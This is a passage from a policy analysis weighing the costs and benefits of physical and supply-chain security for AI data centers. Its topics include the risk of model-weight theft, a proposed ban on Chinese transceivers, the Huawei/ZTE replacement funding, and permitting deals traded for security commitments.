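| Theft of weights, counting the owner's and the public's losses | $20.5 billion | 2% | 13% |

An owner acting alone would therefore pay to prevent a shutdown but probably not to prevent a theft. If the chance of theft is 10%, the measure saves the owner $25 million on average and the rest of the country $1 billion. A rule, or a subsidy of at least $175 million, could get the owner to adopt it, and the benefit to the country would still far exceed the cost.

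Delay limits how much security the government should require. At the same 10% chance, the total benefit is about $1.03 billion. Subtracting the cost of the measure leaves about $825 million, enough to justify roughly six weeks of delay. A rule that added six months would cost more than it saved unless the chance of theft or the public loss were much higher. A theft that helped a rival state build weapons could plausibly cost far more than $20 billion, so people who estimate that loss differently will reasonably disagree about the rule.

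### What a transceiver ban would cost

Analysts who study the proposed American ban on new Chinese transceivers mostly expect higher prices and delays, but they rarely quantify either. In the most specific forecast, Counterpoint Research expects that the Western makers Coherent and Lumentum couldn't replace the output of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months, because they lack clean rooms, automated packaging and experience of producing at that scale, according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*. Demand for high-speed modules already exceeds supply by roughly 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained*.

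Stanciuc reports that Counterpoint analyst Neil Shah also expects cloud companies to get less work out of their accelerators. In *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, Li (2026) similarly warns of stranded GPUs. Leaving GPUs idle would cost much more than paying higher prices for modules. A gigawatt of idle servers costs roughly $600 million a month in financing and lost value, based on Epoch AI's figures for hardware costs and lifespans. If a shortage left a fifth of those servers unconnected for six months, the owner would lose about $720 million, compared with an extra $200 million for a million non-Chinese modules.

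There are reasons to doubt the worst forecasts. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* reports that two equipment vendors said a ban could completely derail the build-out, but they spoke privately and would have to find new suppliers themselves. The reported ban covers new models, so sites could presumably keep buying existing ones for a while. The shortage would then appear gradually, as new accelerators need faster modules.

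Cignal AI (2026) doesn't expect the ban to last. It estimates that Innolight alone had 34% of the $7.7 billion market for data center optics in the first quarter of 2026. Doubt about whether a ban will last gives Western makers less reason to build factories, because their customers may return to Innolight. A later ban with a firm date might therefore move more production than an immediate one that everyone expects the government to abandon.

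### What it cost to remove Huawei and ZTE

The best American record of replacement costs comes from telephone networks. Congress required smaller carriers that receive federal subsidies to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and promised to reimburse them. In 2020 carriers told the FCC that replacement would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion in December of that year. By early 2022 the carriers had asked for $5.6 billion. The FCC approved $4.98 billion of this but had only enough money to pay about 40% of each approved claim.

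In December 2024, four years after the first funding, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Carriers were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but many needed extensions, for reasons that included the lack of money and shortages of equipment and workers. In the meantime, much of the equipment Congress considered dangerous stayed in use.

Part of the increase came from Congress letting larger carriers apply, not from a mistake in the original estimate. Replacing equipment in data centers would also be easier in some ways. Rural carriers had to replace equipment on remote towers while keeping their customers connected, whereas a cloud company has most of its equipment in a few buildings and far more money. But partial funding could easily become a problem again. A small data center operator that expects reimbursement has a good reason to wait for it, so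 a government that orders replacement should secure the money first or make clear that owners will pay.

### The missing price of a high-security site

Nobody seems to have published a detailed cost estimate for a gigawatt-scale site built to Security Level 5. Classified government data centers are a poor guide to the cost because, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) points out, they don't have to meet such demanding requirements for performance and scale.

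Epoch AI's breakdown allows a rough estimate. If shielding, guarded entrances and stronger walls added 10% to the $14 billion cost of everything except computing hardware, the site would cost an extra $1.4 billion, or about 3% of the total. That is most of the $2 billion that the American Security Project expects for extra defences everywhere by 2030.

Even $1.4 billion is small compared with ordinary changes in construction budgets. The price of one Oracle campus in Michigan rose from $7 billion to $16 billion in about a year (Tolomia, 2026, *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*). The developer didn't explain the increase, and the plans may have grown. Still, an industry that keeps building after a $9 billion increase could probably absorb a security bill about a sixth that size, as long as the site opened on time.

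The pilot high-security data center that IFP proposes would help show whether the added security is worth the cost and delay. The government and a cloud company could publish the extra cost, the lost performance and the added construction time without revealing how the defenses worked. Others could then use those figures to replace most of the guesses in the break-even calculation.

### Designing in and retrofitting

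IAPS argues that designing security in is cheaper than adding it later. A month of extra work before the chips arrive costs a one-gigawatt site about $590 million in lost value. A month's shutdown after opening costs it nearly $2 billion in revenue, because the chips keep ageing while they are off. By these figures, work that stops the computers costs more than three times as much after opening. The difference may be small for work that doesn't stop them, such as adding a flow meter with its own alarm.

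An owner can also prepare for a measure without installing it. Suppose spending $100 million during construction on stronger floors, spare space and cable routes would avoid a three-month shutdown later to install shielded racks. The shutdown would cost about $6 billion, so the preparation is worth the money if the chance of needing the racks is above 1.7%. The SL5 task force uses similar reasoning when it asks AI companies to start with the slowest preparations.

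Some owners can avoid the shutdown by waiting until they next replace their servers. They replace most AI servers every three to six years, and a hall is partly empty during the work, so it is a good time to fit shielded racks or replace a cooling controller. The risk remains until then, so waiting makes more sense for a site that rents out ordinary computing than for one that holds a frontier model.

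### Fast, secure or phased

People who want to build first argue that delay helps rivals. InternetUA reports that Microsoft and other companies warned the Trump administration that a transceiver ban could irreparably harm America's lead in AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that early sites let AI companies train better models, which bring in customers and help build the next generation of models. In their model, a one-year delay moves the United States from second to fifth among ten countries as a place to build, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

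That ranking is weaker evidence about the race with China than it may seem. China isn't one of the ten countries. The United Arab Emirates already ranks first without the delay, and the three countries that would overtake the United States are all democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues see as potential partners. Most security measures would also cause delays much shorter than a year. The argument is strongest against a sudden ban that stops many sites at once.

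Those who prioritize security reply that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. The Institute for Progress says that huge investments in AI infrastructure will "count for much less" if adversaries can easily steal the resulting models or sabotage the sites. The SL5 task force worries most about AI companies that are close to automating their own research, because a model stolen at that point could help a rival build more advanced ones.

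Both sides of the debate care about the American lead in AI, so the harm from theft and from delay can be compared in months of lead lost. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, a theft would erase the whole lead, and a security measure would halve the risk of theft. If the measure delayed every American site by two months, it would save more of the lead than it lost only if the chance of theft without it were above 67%. With a delay of one week, the threshold would be about 8%. Delaying a single site would reduce the lead much less, since the other sites would keep running.

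These numbers are a reason to phase in measures according to risk and how hard they are to add later. IAPS recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and later adds protection against the most capable states. Within one site, a developer could similarly choose protective relays, cooling controllers and the building's layout carefully before ordering, test firmware while waiting for the transformers, and reserve the most expensive protections for halls that will hold frontier models.

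If security work is done in phases, the later phases may never happen. Once a site is making money, its owner has a reason to postpone any work that would interrupt operations. To prevent this, a government or major customer could set the date of each phase in advance, or refuse to allow frontier models to run in a hall until the owner has finished the work there.

### Permits in exchange for security

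In early 2025, in the last part of its series *Compute in America*, the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones" to promote both security and speed. Companies could quickly build AI sites of at least 5 GW in these zones. The federal government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their suppliers, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers.

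The government could choose federal land, old coal sites or places with existing nuclear plants for these zones. It could exempt low-impact work from lengthy environmental reviews. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president power over industry for national defence, it could make manufacturers fill these zones' orders for transformers, turbines and switchgear first. The same law would let it offer loans with security conditions.

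For security, IFP lists existing American standards, including the strictest levels of FedRAMP and of the Pentagon's certification for contractors. It accepts that these aren't enough and also wants the government to help directly. Intelligence agencies could track and guard shipments, screen devices before they enter a site, and check the backgrounds of staff. Government teams could try to break in and report what they find. These services would be particularly useful against tampering by suppliers, because few companies know which factories a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated.

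The federal government has attached conditions to its help before. IFP points out that a 2009 program to modernise the grid required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan. Companies that take money under the 2022 CHIPS Act have to limit their expansion in countries such as China, and the government can reclaim the money if they break the conditions.

The exchange looks attractive because time is valuable. By the Carnegie estimates, opening three months sooner would be worth roughly $1.8 billion to a one-gigawatt site, nine times the cost of the $200 million measure. A government could therefore ask for a lot of security without paying cash. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also favour fast-tracking projects that meet public goals, though their examples are mostly about energy and the local economy.

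The government can offer companies speed in exchange for security only if it controls what is causing the delay. Faster permits won't help a site that is waiting for a transformer, and moving one customer up the queue moves a utility or a hospital down it. The government also loses bargaining power if companies can get most of the speed without the security requirements, because few will then volunteer to meet them. In January 2025, President Biden opened federal land to AI data centers with some security requirements, which IFP considered too weak. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers.

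The exchange may harm other people. IFP suggests that the government could waive some environmental reviews and, if necessary, override state and local rules. Residents would then get more pollution or noise so that a company could afford better security. occamedge cites xAI as a warning, because the company built its first Memphis site very quickly and now faces a lawsuit for running equipment without air permits. Speeding up approval by removing duplicated paperwork is much easier to defend than speeding it up by waiving pollution limits.

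Security requirements are harder to enforce once a company has its permits and power, because the government then has less to withhold. The government could release loans and electricity in stages, as each hall passed its security tests, but this would work only if it had enough inspectors. A three-month wait for an inspector would use up the three months the company had gained.

### Who should pay

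Owners should probably pay for most measures that keep a site running, because they lose the most when it stops. Public money is easier to justify for protection against theft by foreign states, where most of the loss may fall on people other than the owners, and for services that only a government can provide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue against subsidising the industry's electricity or taxes, since sites that get online quickly are already very profitable. The same argument applies to subsidies for ordinary security equipment.

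A rule that covers every competitor may work better than a subsidy. IFP argues that a company that invests heavily in security risks falling behind rivals that don't, and a common rule removes much of that disadvantage. If every company had to spend an extra $200 million per gigawatt, spread over five years, the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a site would rise by about 0.5%, which customers would hardly notice. Tariffs can cost much more. In the Carnegie model, a 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it, reduces the value of a one-gigawatt site by about $1.7 billion.

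Fixed security costs are harder for smaller companies to bear. A rule that requires every operator to employ 50 security specialists would cost a 20 MW site as much as a one-gigawatt site, so it could push small operators out of the market. Shared laboratories would spread the cost of testing. The government could also apply the strictest rules only to sites that hold frontier models, which mostly belong to or serve companies that can afford to comply.

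### When slower building is not a loss

The thresholds above treat delay as a cost, which is clearly right for the owner but less clear for everyone else. When one site opens late, some of its customers go to a competitor, which gains part of what the owner loses. Residents who worry about electricity prices or pollution may prefer a later opening. Some members of Congress have proposed a moratorium on new data centers and would presumably count delay as a benefit.

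Delay can occasionally help even the owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a 5% change in revenue changes a site's value by about 8.5%, more than a one-year delay does. A company that waited will have bought fewer chips it can't use if demand for AI disappoints, and may still get a better generation of chips for its money if demand stays strong. But few owners would choose to wait now, because customers are paying high prices for computing that is available soon.

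The effect of delay on the international race depends on who slows down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to build faster, say the need is for a shift in relative progress, "not for an overall acceleration." A security rule that delayed American and Chinese sites equally would leave the gap unchanged, while a rule that applied only in the United States would narrow it. An agreement among the democracies on common security requirements would not slow China, but it would at least stop companies from moving to the ally with the weakest rules.

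The public's cost of delay could therefore be higher or lower than the owner's. If the public's cost were zero, the $200 million measure would be worth requiring at a 2% chance of a $20 billion loss, even if it caused a two-month delay. The owner would still lose more than $1 billion from the delay and would have a strong reason to oppose the rule.
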